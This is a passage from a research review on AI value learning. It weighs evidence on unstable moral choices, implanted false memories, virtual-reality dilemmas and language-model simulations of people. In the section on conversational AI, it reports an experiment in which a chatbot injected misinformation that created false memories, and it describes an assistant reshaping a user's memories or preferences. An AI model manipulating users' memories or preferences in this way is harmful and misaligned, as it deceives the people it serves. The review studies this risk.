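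Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise, because people were less consistent on pairs they found difficult, when they took more features into account, and when they took longer to answer. But noise would have more effect on difficult choices too. To estimate difficulty, Keswani and colleagues use a form of noisy rationality in which the participant gives each patient a score and

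ln(chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B) = score of A − score of B

A participant whose values never change would depart from her usual answer 6 per cent of the time if the scores differed by 2.75, and 20 per cent of the time if they differed by 1.39. Fixed values and a constant amount of noise could therefore produce the whole range of results.

The evidence is better that participants changed how they weighed the patients' features. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the models from different sessions agreed on 10,000 random pairs. The models agreed less when more time had passed between sessions, and noise alone should not produce that pattern. But the correlation was weak (−0.12), and boredom with the task could also explain a change over time.

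To find out what kind of change was happening, Keswani and colleagues divided people by whether their answers and their models were more or less stable than average:

| Answers | Models | People | How their choices developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on the features that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Also simplified, from a more complicated starting point |
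| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their importance |

The 147 people who were stable in both respects may have worked out what they thought about kidney allocation, in which case an AI should learn from their later answers. Or they may have got tired and started ignoring most of the information, in which case it should learn from their earlier ones. The 153 people who were unstable in both respects may have been reconsidering the problem or paying little attention. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show why people changed, and that researchers also need to know people's reasons.

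The instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network for each person, and its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable in both respects than for the group that was stable in both. A language model trained on everyone's answers reduced the difference to 5 points but was worse at predicting every group. In three of four tests, predictions for the most unstable group also became less accurate as more questions passed after training. Steady noise would make predictions equally bad throughout, so the growing errors suggest that something about these people's choices was changing.

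Many participants dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually persistent. The five sessions took little more than a week, and the patients were hypothetical. The experiment therefore shows how unreliable a single record of someone's moral choices can be, but provides little evidence about the effects of a different life. An AI that compared the teacher's choices under pasts A and B would have to repeat each choice many times before attributing a difference to her childhood.

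### Evidence that would settle the question

A better experiment would combine the strengths of these studies. Researchers would randomly assign who has the experience, as in the mentoring programme. They would repeat some questions within a session to measure noise, since few people's values change in half an hour, and ask them again years later. They would also record what people expect each choice to lead to.

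To take invented figures, suppose people change 15 per cent of their answers when researchers ask again after half an hour and 25 per cent when they ask after five years. The extra 10 percentage points are a rough measure of real change. Now suppose the researchers give everyone the same accurate information about the consequences before each set of questions, and the five-year figure falls to 18 per cent while the half-hour figure stays the same. About 7 of the 10 points would then be due to changed beliefs and about 3 to changed values. The method would not work for every belief, because researchers have no accurate information to give the devout teacher and the secular teacher about whether God hears prayers.

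The experience would also have to be much larger than 92 hours with a student. Visa lotteries might provide one, because they choose at random which applicants may emigrate. Researchers could question all the applicants before the draw and follow the winners and losers for twenty years, along with the children they bring up. If the two groups still wanted much the same things once they agreed about the facts, Dai's objection would be weaker than it looks. If their values moved far apart, researchers would have good reason to distrust records from invented pasts, even before considering the effects that only false memories have.

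A lottery would show only the average effect on a group, which can hide opposite changes within it, as in the war studies. To learn how another life would have affected one person, researchers would have to run both lives, which is possible only in Shah's imagined setting.

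## What false, missing and implanted memories do to choices

Since the 1990s, psychologists have persuaded adults that they went through childhood events that never happened, and in some experiments then observed their choices. These experiments are the closest real equivalents of the invented pasts in Shah's proposal, although the invented past can be as short as one afternoon. They test whether researchers can give someone a false past and whether that person then chooses differently.

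### Lost in a shopping centre

Loftus and Pickrell (1995) gave 24 adults short accounts of four childhood events, all supposedly supplied by an older relative. Three were true, and one, about getting lost in a shopping mall, was invented. After a written survey and two interviews, six people (25 per cent) reported remembering the invented event. Lawyers and expert witnesses still cite the experiment in sexual abuse cases, although critics have long complained that the sample was tiny and the definition of a memory unclear.

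*Lost in the mall again* (Murphy, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 people. Each participant had a relative who was confident that the participant had never got lost in a shopping centre as a child, and who described the family's usual shopping trips. The researchers excluded another 63 people whose relatives thought it might have happened. They then wrote a false story for each participant, with local details. In one, a five-year-old runs ahead to the sweets aisle of Dunnes Stores in Charleville, can't find their mother and cries until an elderly lady helps. Over the next few weeks, interviewers asked twice about each story, pressed for details and encouraged people to imagine what they could not recall.

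The false memories became more common with each round of questions. According to the researchers' coding, 15 per cent of participants remembered at least part of the event in the written survey, 19 per cent in the first interview and 35 per cent in the second. One participant who had remembered nothing the week before now described running down some stairs into a clothes shop and meeting an old woman with grey hair and a navy skirt.

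Most of these memories were partial, and the participants themselves were more cautious than the coders. When the interviewers asked directly, 14 per cent said they remembered getting lost. Another 52 per cent said they did not remember it but believed it had happened. The share of people who acquired a false past therefore depends heavily on the definition:

| What counts | Share of participants |
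|---|---|
| Coders judge that the person remembers most of the event | 8% |
| Coders judge that the person remembers at least part of it | 35% |
| The person claims to remember it | 14% |
| The person claims to remember it or believe it | 66% |
| Andrews and Brewin's stricter criteria | 4% |

The last figure, 4 per cent, comes from *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin's reanalysis of the same interviews, which checked how many of six core details of the invented story people recalled. It found that 20 per cent of those the original coders had credited with a full memory, and 58 per cent of those credited with a partial one, did not recall being lost. *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* (Szojka, Block and La Rooy, 2025) reports that the average was 1.47 details out of six. About half of the accounts also contained something that may really have happened, such as getting lost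 in a different shop. Andrews and Brewin reached their figure by excluding people with such experiences, requiring a minimum number of core details and considering whether people themselves claimed to remember.

*Still Lost in the Mall*, a reply by Wade and colleagues (2025), objects that people always reconstruct their memories, so we should expect a false memory to contain fragments of real ones, general knowledge and guesses. Neither side has a precise measurement. Szojka and colleagues point out that agreement between coders was weak in both analyses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, it was as low as 0.60 for the original coding and 0.49 for the reanalysis.

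Although a court has good reason to ask whether a memory is entirely false, the 66 per cent is more relevant to Shah's proposal, because a constructed history includes a past that somebody only believes in. One advantage of inventing a woman's past was that the researchers would know exactly what she had heard about the ferry. But if people build a false memory partly from their own lives, as Andrews and Brewin found, the researchers know only what they suggested. The participant supplied the navy skirt, which nobody had mentioned, when the interviewer asked what the woman in the memory looked like.

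Participants whom the coders judged to have a false memory also rated it as less clear than their true memories, with an average of 3.2 out of 10 compared with 6.1. They were less willing to testify in court that the false event had happened. When the interviewers revealed that one of the four stories was false, 85 per cent of participants identified it. Murphy and colleagues note that some may have done so by elimination, because their families often told many of the true stories.

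### Believing without remembering

Geraerts, Bernstein and colleagues (2008), in *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, tested whether a false belief about their past changes what people eat. They asked 180 Dutch students about their early experiences with food. A week later they told the students that a computer had used their answers to create a profile of their childhood. For 120 of them, chosen at random, the profile included the false statement that they had got sick after eating egg salad.

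The researchers then offered everyone sandwiches with a choice of five fillings, supposedly as a thank-you. An experimenter who did not know which profile each student had received noted what they took. Four months later, another experimenter invited the students to a tasting session that seemed unrelated to the first study, and 153 of them came.

The researchers left out a few students who might really have been sick, and classed 41 of the remaining 117 in the egg-salad group as believers. These students had become more confident that the event had happened and reported a memory of it or a belief in it. Only three of the 41 reported a memory. The other 38 believed it had happened without remembering it, much as most of us believe we were vaccinated as babies.

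At the first meal, the believers ate fewer egg-salad sandwiches than the control group, by 0.63 standard deviations. But students who had heard the story and not believed it also ate fewer, by 0.81, so just thinking about being sick probably put people off. Four months later, the believers still ate 0.66 standard deviations fewer than the control group and 0.44 fewer than the nonbelievers. They ate about as many of the other sandwiches as everyone else.

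Those later differences may overstate the belief's effect. Chance determined who heard the story but not who believed it, and students who had never liked egg salad may have found it easier to believe that it once made them sick. A fairer comparison includes everyone who heard the story. If the believers were 0.66 below the control group and 0.44 below the nonbelievers, the nonbelievers were about 0.2 below the control group. The average reduction across the 35 believers and 54 nonbelievers at the second meal was therefore roughly 0.4. This approximation assumes that consumption varied by a similar amount in each group, and it leaves out 14 students who fitted neither description.

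A larger dataset suggests a much smaller average effect, at least on what people say. *The consequences of suggesting false childhood food events* (Bernstein, Scoboria and Arnold, 2015) combined eight experiments with 1,369 people, including the Dutch students. Experimenters falsely told some participants that they had got sick from a food such as eggs, pickles or strawberry ice cream, and others that they had loved asparagus the first time they tried it. Everyone then rated how much they liked the food and how willing they would be to eat it at a party or order it in a restaurant.

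Bernstein and colleagues wanted to know whether the suggestion worked directly, for example by making people think about vomiting, or only through what people came to believe about their past. They estimated each link separately, in standard deviations. Hearing the suggestion raised belief in the event by 0.24, and belief changed liking for the food by 0.26 in the suggested direction. The effect that passes through belief is the product of the two:

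0.24 × 0.26 ≈ 0.06

The total effect of the suggestion on liking was also 0.06, and once the model accounted for belief, the direct effect was close to zero (−0.01). So the suggestion seems to have changed people's tastes only by changing what they believed about their childhood. The total effect on willingness to eat the food was 0.04, which might be due to chance.

A coefficient of 0.06 is small. It implies that people who heard the suggestion differed from those who did not by about 0.12 standard deviations, so the average person who heard it would be further in the suggested direction than about 55 per cent of the others. The average effect is this small partly because many people never believed the story.

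Combining the data provided enough people with false memories to compare them with people who had only false beliefs. The two groups' preferences changed by similar amounts. Happy stories changed preferences more than unpleasant ones, so it may be easier to make someone like a food, such as asparagus, than to make them dislike one, such as eggs.

The evidence that belief causes the effect has the same weakness as the Dutch comparison. The model does not include how much people liked the food beforehand, because some of the experiments did not measure it. Someone who has always disliked eggs might be more likely to believe the story and also rate eggs lower afterwards, without the belief affecting the rating. The difference of 0.12 is more reliable because it comes from comparing everyone who heard a suggestion with everyone who did not.

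### A new belief or a new taste

False memories changed what people chose to eat in these experiments, but they may have changed only people's beliefs, and Dai's objection depends on a change in values. A student who wrongly believes that egg salad once made her ill may like it as much as ever but avoid it because she expects it to make her ill again.

There is some evidence that tastes changed too. At the tasting session four months later, believers gave the egg-salad sandwiches lower marks for appearance and flavour. Believing that egg salad is risky would be no reason to say it tastes worse. But an earlier dislike could also explain these marks, and people often taste what they expect to taste.

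The effect can also spread beyond the food in the story. In *Suggesting childhood food illness results in reduced eating behavior*, Scoboria, Mazzoni and Jarry (2008) told people they had probably been sick from spoiled peach yogurt as children. A week later, at what seemed to be a marketing test, they liked peach yogurt less than a control group did and ate less yogurt of every flavour, but ate as many crackers as the control group. Researchers who added an illness from spoiled yogurt to someone's past would therefore need to watch for changes in choices they had not meant to alter.

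False beliefs tend to weaken with time. In *The persistence of false beliefs*, Laney, Bowman Fowler and colleagues (2008) brought people back two weeks after giving them a false suggestion about food. Their confidence that the event had happened had diminished but not disappeared, and so had its effect on their preferences. Their false beliefs were also somewhat weaker than the beliefs of participants who had really had the experience. If this is true of other events, an invented past will affect people's choices less than the same past would if they had lived it.

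These experiments are all about what people like to eat. Someone can stop liking egg salad without caring any less about her sister, her promises or her privacy. No one in the experiments acquired a false memory of something like a friend's betrayal and then had to decide whom to trust with money. The experiments are direct evidence that an invented past can change choices, but weak evidence that it changes the values an AI would most need to get right.

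### When people learn the truth

The researchers would have to tell the retired teacher that her memories of the school library are false to find out whether her taste for solitude depends on them. This test works only if people can stop believing in an invented past, which they mostly can.

Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Unringing the bell*, followed the same 123 Irish participants after the interviewers had explained the deception. Before the explanation, 14 per cent said they remembered getting lost and a further 52 per cent believed it had happened. Immediately afterwards, only 7 per cent still believed it, but 11 per cent still said they remembered it. Three days later, 8 per cent of the 101 people who answered a follow-up survey believed the event had happened and 6 per cent remembered it.

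People stopped believing the memory sooner than they stopped having it. Just after hearing the truth, 13 people still remembered getting lost, but nine of them said it had not happened. Psychologists call this a nonbelieved memory. The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget had a famous one, of his nanny fighting off a man who was trying to kidnap him. As an adult he learned that the nanny had made the story up, but he could still picture the attack vividly.

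Some of the people who went on believing may have been right. Two participants thought they had got lost in different circumstances from those in the story, and parents forget things too. One relative with four children admitted it would be easy to mix up which child did what. Others' reasons had more to do with the experiment. One participant said the event had come to feel real after so much time spent on it.

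More forceful suggestion produces more false memories, and more of them remain after correction. Greene and colleagues describe an experiment by Oeberst and colleagues in which interviewers used either mild or heavy suggestion over three sessions. False memories formed in 27 per cent of participants given mild suggestion and 56 per cent of those given heavy suggestion. After the interviewers explained how memories can come from photographs or family stories, the figures fell to 15 and 23 per cent. A year later, when all the participants knew the truth, about a quarter still remembered the false event or accepted that it had happened.

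A warning in advance may not help much. In blind implantation, researchers falsely tell people that they reported an event in an earlier questionnaire. *Trained but still tricked* (2025) describes an attempt to protect people by teaching them to check where a memory comes from. Afterwards, 20 per cent of the trained group held a false belief about the event, compared with 22 per cent of those who had done an unrelated task. The training did not reduce false memories either.

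Greene and colleagues find it reassuring that most of the remaining memories were nonbelieved, because the pooled food experiments suggest that people act on what they believe. The inference is reasonable, but they did not measure any choices after the explanation, and Geraerts and colleagues did not offer the students another sandwich after telling them the truth. It is therefore still unknown whether the teacher would give up her taste for solitude along with her belief in the library. She could keep the taste if she has grown used to quiet evenings in the meantime.

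### Edited videos and conversations with AI

The false stories about childhood so far all came from relatives, questionnaires or interviewers, but recordings can also persuade people. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* reports an experiment in which people watched doctored videos that seemed to prove they had performed certain actions. When the researchers told them the truth a few hours later, their belief in the actions fell sharply, but they often still had mental images that felt much like genuine memories.

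People can also form false memories without seeing a picture. *A mega-analysis of memory reports from eight peer-reviewed false memory implantation studies*, which covers 423 participants, classifies 30 per cent of them as having a false memory and another 23 per cent as accepting the event to some degree. The share with a false memory was 46 per cent when the suggestion included details about the person's own life, asked them to imagine the event, and came without a photograph of it. A chatbot with enough details about a user's life could make this kind of suggestion in an ordinary conversation.

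*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an American experiment in which a conversational AI gave users small pieces of misinformation. These users had more false memories than other participants and remembered less of the correct information. Such errors are much smaller than an invented childhood, but the Irish interviewers spoke to each participant only twice, while an AI assistant might talk to its user every day for years.

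This creates a problem even for an AI that learns values from ordinary data. Suppose the teacher's AI assistant once wrongly suggested that she had always been happiest on her own, and she later gives this as a reason for refusing a bungalow near her sister. The assistant would then learn from a past it had helped to invent. In Carroll and colleagues' model, an AI similarly changes the preferences it is supposed to satisfy, but here the assistant changes her memories first and may have no goal in doing so.

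The assistant could not easily detect the error from how she tells the story. Murphy and colleagues showed 1,006 members of the public extracts from the interviews about the shopping centre. The readers thought the event had really happened 70 per cent of the time when the participant had claimed to remember it, and 58 per cent of the time when the participant neither remembered nor believed it. The readers had no warning that some of the stories might be false, so an AI that expected some errors might do better.

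### From one afternoon to a whole life

The teacher's invented pasts consist of years of similar days. She would have to remember sharing a bedroom in a crowded house, or going back to boarding school each September, and not just a single event. *Implanting false autobiographical memories for repeated events* reports the first evidence that researchers can create false memories of repeated experiences. All earlier experiments had used single events.

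People seem less likely to believe in a false event if it supposedly happened repeatedly. In *The Effect of Plausibility and Suggested Event Frequency on the Implantation*, Moldoveanu, Shahvaroughi and colleagues (2026) describe a blind implantation experiment with 103 people. They presented each person with five events that the person had supposedly reported, four true and one false. The false event was either plausible or implausible, and had supposedly happened either once or repeatedly. Depending on the measure, the share of people who acquired a false belief or memory ranged from 9 per cent for an implausible, repeated event to 52 per cent for a plausible event that happened once. Plausibility and supposed frequency mainly affected beliefs. They hardly affected ratings of memory before the researchers asked people to imagine the event.

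If people accept plausible pasts more readily, the experiments will work best on the people who need them least. A woman with five brothers would easily believe that her house was crowded, but she probably already knows how she feels about company. The researchers would learn most by giving her a past very unlike her own, such as a childhood in a city where nobody has worked for two hundred years, but she would be most likely to reject that kind of past.

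The difficulty also grows with the number of episodes. Suppose a new childhood needs only ten, and a person believes or remembers each one with a probability of 0.66, the share in the Irish experiment. If the episodes were independent, the chance that she accepts all ten would be

0.66¹⁰ ≈ 0.016

or about one in 64. With a probability of 0.35, the share whom the coders credited with a memory, it would be about one in 36,000. The episodes would not really be independent, because someone who accepts one story is probably more likely to accept the next, and ten stories about the same school might support each other. But each would also have to compete with what she really remembers, such as the house she lived in at the time.

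In the experiments, details from people's real lives made the false story easier to believe. The story, about a shopping centre, came third in a list of otherwise true stories, named a real shop, and seemed to come from a trusted relative. Someone given a whole new past has no true stories among the false ones. She would have to be convinced without that help, unless the researchers replaced her real memories directly with invented ones, as Shah's assumption allows.

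Shah's researchers could therefore ignore how often suggestion fails, but they would still need to know how a complete invented past affects someone's choices. A single invented episode is a poor guide to that. The Dutch students kept their friends, their language and two decades of real experience, so it is not surprising that a false memory of a bad sandwich changed little except what they ate for lunch. We can't just multiply that effect by the number of days in a childhood. Many invented episodes might cancel out or add nothing new, or together they might change something that no single one could, such as whether the person expects other people to be kind. Finding out would mean deceiving people about far more than a meal, which would be hard to justify even if someone could do it.

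## Whether people choose in virtual worlds as they do in life

Virtual reality experiments vary a person's environment (e) and leave their memories (m) unchanged, the reverse of experiments that implant false memories. The following studies therefore can't show how someone with an invented childhood would behave in a virtual world. But they do test another assumption of Shah's proposal, that choices in a simulation are good evidence of what a person values.

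### Trolley problems on paper and on screen

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people say they would divert the trolley but not push the man.

In *Affective basis of judgment-behavior discrepancy in virtual experiences of moral dilemmas*, Patil, Cogoni and colleagues (2014) gave 40 people four dilemmas of the first kind, once as text and once as animated scenes on a computer monitor. The two sessions were an average of 102 days apart. In the text session, participants judged whether it was appropriate to sacrifice one person to save two or five. In the virtual session, they had ten seconds to press a button, then watched the result, including the bodies on the track. The 34 people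 analysed favoured sacrificing the one in 76 per cent of their text judgements and 95 per cent of their virtual acts.

Patil and colleagues also measured skin conductance, which rises when people are emotionally aroused. It rose more in the virtual dilemmas, even after the researchers adjusted for people's reactions to similar scenes without a dilemma. But the virtual recordings covered the deaths as well as the decision, so some of the arousal may have been a reaction to the deaths.

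The gap depended on which session came first. Of the 19 people who started with the text, 11 sacrificed the one person more often in the virtual session and none did so less often. Of the 15 who started with the virtual scenes, only four did so more often in the virtual session. These people may have wanted to be consistent or remembered the scenes when they read the text.

Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Morality*, tested the footbridge version of the trolley problem with a headset and a joystick. Of the 20 people in the virtual scene, 70 per cent pushed the man. Of another 20 who read about it, 20 per cent thought pushing him was acceptable and 10 per cent said they would do it. Heart rates rose by about five beats a minute in the virtual dilemma and hardly changed among the readers, but the size of the rise did not predict who pushed.

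The virtual scene also included a voice that was not in the text. It told participants that they could save the five by pushing the large person, and that if they were going to push, they should do it now, though the choice was theirs. Some participants may have taken this as a hint about what the experimenters wanted.

Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, review 29 papers, 26 of them with experiments. In the following comparisons, more people always sacrificed the one in virtual reality, but the size of the gap varied greatly:

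| Experiment | Dilemma | Text | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues, 34 people | Diverting a threat | 76% | 95% |
| Francis and colleagues, 40 students | Footbridge | 20% | 70% |
| Francis and colleagues, 60 members of the public | Footbridge | 10% | 63% |
| 82 people, in Pucci and Gagliardi's review | Footbridge, pushing | 18% | 53% |
| 107 people, in the same review | Footbridge | 31% | 43% |
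| 60 people, in the same review | Trolley | 77% | 82% |

Two exploratory meta-analyses published with the 82-person experiment support a real difference between the formats in the footbridge dilemma, according to Pucci and Gagliardi. The explanation is less certain. Patil, Francis and their colleagues thought that seeing the victims makes people care more about the outcome. But in the 82-person experiment and its follow-up, changing how vividly participants saw and heard the harm did not significantly change their choices.

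Psychologists usually call sacrificing the one person the utilitarian choice. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticises this label because it assumes a disputed theory of moral judgement. Someone might push the man to save lives, to follow the voice's suggestion, or because they can't bear to do nothing. An AI could not identify the reason from a record of the push alone.

### Putting a number on each life

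Some researchers want to use choices in virtual reality to set the values of self-driving cars, which would be a small, practical form of value learning. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car. Two obstacles came out of the fog, one in each lane, and the driver had to choose which to hit. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. Each driver faced nine pairs with four seconds to decide and nine with one second.

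The main model gives each obstacle a single number, its value of life. Apart from small biases towards one lane or the other, the difference between two obstacles' values sets the chance that a driver saves each one. Keswani and colleagues used the same form of noisy rationality for kidney patients. For example, when drivers had four seconds, the fitted values were 2.76 for a boy and 2.12 for a man, which gives a predicted 65.5 per cent chance of saving the boy.

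Sütfeld and colleagues fitted the values to nine tenths of the choices, predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every choice. When people had four seconds to decide, the predictions were right 91.6 per cent of the time. A model with a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairs did slightly worse, at 89.3 per cent, because each pair came up only about six times.

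A model with five values, for an empty lane, objects, animals, people and groups, was right 91.2 per cent of the time. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from preferences that hardly anyone disputes, such as saving a person rather than an object. The full model is less informative about choices between people. It gives the man a slightly higher value than the woman, but drivers hit the man in four of the five trials that paired them and allowed four seconds to choose.

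Sütfeld and colleagues also left out three people who did the opposite of what the model predicted in more than half of their trials. These participants may have misunderstood the task, but people with unusual values would look the same in the data.

With one second to decide, accuracy fell to 80.8 per cent. When one lane was empty, drivers hit the obstacle in the other lane 12.0 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent when they had four seconds. The range of the fitted values also shrank by half. An observer who assumed that λ, the randomness of the choices, was the same under both time limits would conclude that people in a hurry care half as much whether they hit a person or an object, but it is much more likely that haste made their choices noisier. The collisions when a lane was empty support this explanation only if we assume that nobody wanted to hit something for no reason.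 That assumption is itself a model of people's mistakes, though an uncontroversial one.

The format seems to affect driving choices less than choices in the footbridge dilemma. *How does the method change what we measure?* compared text with virtual reality in two traffic experiments, with 85 and 93 participants, and found only minor differences. Perhaps most people have spent enough time in cars to imagine the scene from a description.

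But people who choose the same way in two formats may still choose differently in real life. Pucci and Gagliardi cite a virtual reality experiment with 189 people in which 70 per cent were willing to sacrifice themselves to save five to seven pedestrians. The drivers were in no real danger, so their choices may show what they hope they would do rather than what they would do.

### Five mice and an electric shock

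Researchers cannot ethically stage a real trolley problem with human victims, so Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) used mice in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. Each student entered a laboratory with two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. In fact, the machine gave no shocks.

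Of 192 students, 84 per cent pressed the button. Of another 83 who only read about the situation, 66 per cent said they would press it. Real behaviour therefore differed from written answers in the same direction as virtual behaviour did in other experiments. This supports the view that people in virtual reality act more as they really would, but only indirectly, because this experiment had no virtual version.

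The students said afterwards that they had been, on average, 55 per cent sure there would be no shocks, so for many of them the real dilemma was partly hypothetical. They still felt very uncomfortable, however, and leaving out the 12 who had been completely sure there would be none did not change the findings.

One or two weeks earlier, the students had rated the options in ten written dilemmas. These ratings did not predict who would press the button, although ratings in the other group did predict answers to the written mouse dilemma. If this is right, an AI could not use a person's written answers to predict what that person would do. That would be a bigger problem for value learning than a difference in averages, which an AI could correct for.

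The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Bostyn and colleagues measured the link with an odds ratio, which is 1 if there is no link. It was 2.14 for the written dilemma and 1.35 for the real one. The published statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the real dilemma, which includes 2.14, so the two links might be equally strong. Their Bayesian analysis favoured no link over a link by 5.6 to 1, and *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (Bostyn and Roets, 2019) defends the sample size. But the students in the written group answered the mouse question straight after the other dilemmas, which may have made their answers more consistent.

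Colman, Gold and Pulford note in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they compared hypothetical and real choices before Bostyn and colleagues did. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* describes one of their experiments, in which participants' choices affected a real donation to a Ugandan orphanage. Participants could take meals away from one child to spare five others. More people intervened than said they would in a standard written trolley problem, but this may be because losing a meal is much less serious than being killed.

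Bostyn and colleagues report that in *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012), people were more willing to hurt others for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical.

### A victim everyone knew was virtual

In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, participants believed they were giving electric shocks to a man whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. In one version, 65 per cent of 40 people obeyed the experimenter up to the maximum of 450 volts, despite the man's screams. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, calculated that 43.6 per cent of 740 people did so across 21 versions.

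In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) replaced the man in Milgram's experiments with a computer-generated woman who was clearly not real. Twenty-three participants saw and heard her throughout, while 11 met her briefly and then received her answers as text, without any protests. All 11 in the text group gave all 20 shocks, as did 17 of the 23 who saw and heard her. The true share of people who give every shock when they can see her may be lower, because Slater and colleagues excluded one person who stopped after five shocks and another who had decided beforehand to leave early.

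Twelve of the 23 who could see her said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11 in the text group. The average heart rate of those who could see her rose from 70 beats a minute at rest to 78 near the end, while the text group's went from 78 to 79.

Participants' hesitation suggests that they were concerned for the woman. Near the end she stopped answering, and the rules required participants to treat silence as a wrong answer. Those who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before declaring the answer wrong, compared with seven seconds in the text group. Eight of them read the question out again. Two participants had earlier stressed the correct answer to help her, which would be pointless if they had acted only on their knowledge that she felt nothing.

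So people can show concern in a simulation even when they know that nobody is there to benefit. But this knowledge still affected what they did, and some said they could continue only by reassuring themselves that nothing was really happening. An AI that counted the shocks and ignored the hesitation would overestimate how willing these people are to hurt someone.

Differences between conditions may be better evidence of real behavior than the overall level of obedience. Milgram also found that people were more likely to refuse when the victim was closer to them, although his victims protested more violently than the virtual woman did. Researchers might therefore learn from a simulation that people find it harder to hurt someone they can see, but not how many would do so in real life.

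In Shah's version, the person's false memories could include the belief that the world is real. This would remove the problem, but only by deceiving her. If she is not deceived, m includes the knowledge that she is in a simulation, which Christiano thought could itself change a person's values.

### Which choice to believe

Suppose the retired teacher writes that she would never push the man off the bridge, and then pushes him in virtual reality. Her written answer may be misleading because she could not imagine five people shouting for help, or because she wanted to seem trustworthy. Bostyn and colleagues suggest both kinds of explanation for the gap they found. But the push could also be misleading, because she had ten seconds to decide, a voice had suggested it, and the man was only an animation.

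There is some evidence for each explanation. In the 107-person footbridge experiment, people in virtual reality tended to explain their choice by what would happen to the others, while readers more often mentioned the consequences for themselves. This suggests that the virtual scene made people think about the victims. But Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment in which people interrogating an imaginary terrorist used physical torture more often in virtual reality than in text, perhaps because they were treating it as a game.

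Researchers could test the explanations by changing one thing at a time. If readers who see photographs of the scene and hear the shouting also say they would push, the text probably left out something that mattered to them. If people in virtual reality no longer push when the voice is silent and they have a minute to think, those who pushed originally probably did so because they were rushed or because the voice prompted them.

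A better test would give the same people written, virtual and real versions of the same choice. The real version need not involve deception. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, Caspar (2021) has volunteers take turns giving each other real, mildly painful shocks on an experimenter's orders. Researchers could add written and virtual versions and see which better predicts what each person does in the real version.

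Comparing group averages would not show whether each person chooses the same way in virtual reality as in life. Suppose 70 per cent of people refuse an order in each setting. If the two choices were unrelated, only 58 per cent of people would make the same choice in both (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). Even predicting a person's real act would not settle what they value, because people make mistakes in real life too.

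Repeated tests might also change the person. *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality* reports that people who had experienced virtual harassment from the victim's point of view conformed less in a later virtual version of Milgram's experiment. If researchers put the teacher through hundreds of virtual worlds, her last choices might reflect her experiences in the earlier ones.

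*Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) came closer to combining an invented past with an invented world. Fourteen professional actors developed characters with a director, then played them in a restaging of Milgram's experiment without knowing everything about the situation. But the actors knew their characters were fictional and kept their own memories, so when one refused to give a shock, it would be hard to tell whether the actor or the character had refused.

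## Using models of people in place of people

Someone playing a part keeps their own memories, but a computer model of that person could be given any past. If the model also chose as the person would, researchers could use it to learn how a retired teacher would choose after any childhood and in any world, without involving her. Most attempts use language models, which imitate people from descriptions of their lives. A whole-brain emulation, a much more distant prospect, would simulate the person's brain cell by cell.

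### Models built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours, asking for their life story and views on society, with follow-up questions of its own. The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. They repeated the tests two weeks later.

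To simulate someone, the researchers gave a language model the transcript of that person's interview, told it to imitate the person and asked it the survey questions. They left out questions that overlapped too much with the interview. They first published the work as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* and revised it in 2026 with a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5.

People don't always give the same answer twice, so it would be unfair to expect a model to match every answer. Park and colleagues therefore compare the model's accuracy with people's own consistency. Suppose the teacher answers 150 questions and repeats 120 of her answers two weeks later, so her consistency is 80 per cent. If the model matches 105 of her original answers, or 70 per cent, its normalised accuracy is

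0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875

This score can make a model look better than it is. On the General Social Survey, a program that ignored the individual and always gave the commonest answer would match 59.3 per cent of answers. Since people repeated 79.5 per cent of their own, the program's normalised accuracy would be 75 per cent. The last column below instead shows how far each simulation gets from the commonest answer towards people's own consistency:

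| What the model knows about the person | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always the commonest answer) | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

Normalised accuracy can exceed 100 per cent. If someone gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten, two of her answers will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that always gave her usual answer would match her answers 90 per cent of the time, for a normalised accuracy of about 110 per cent (90/82).

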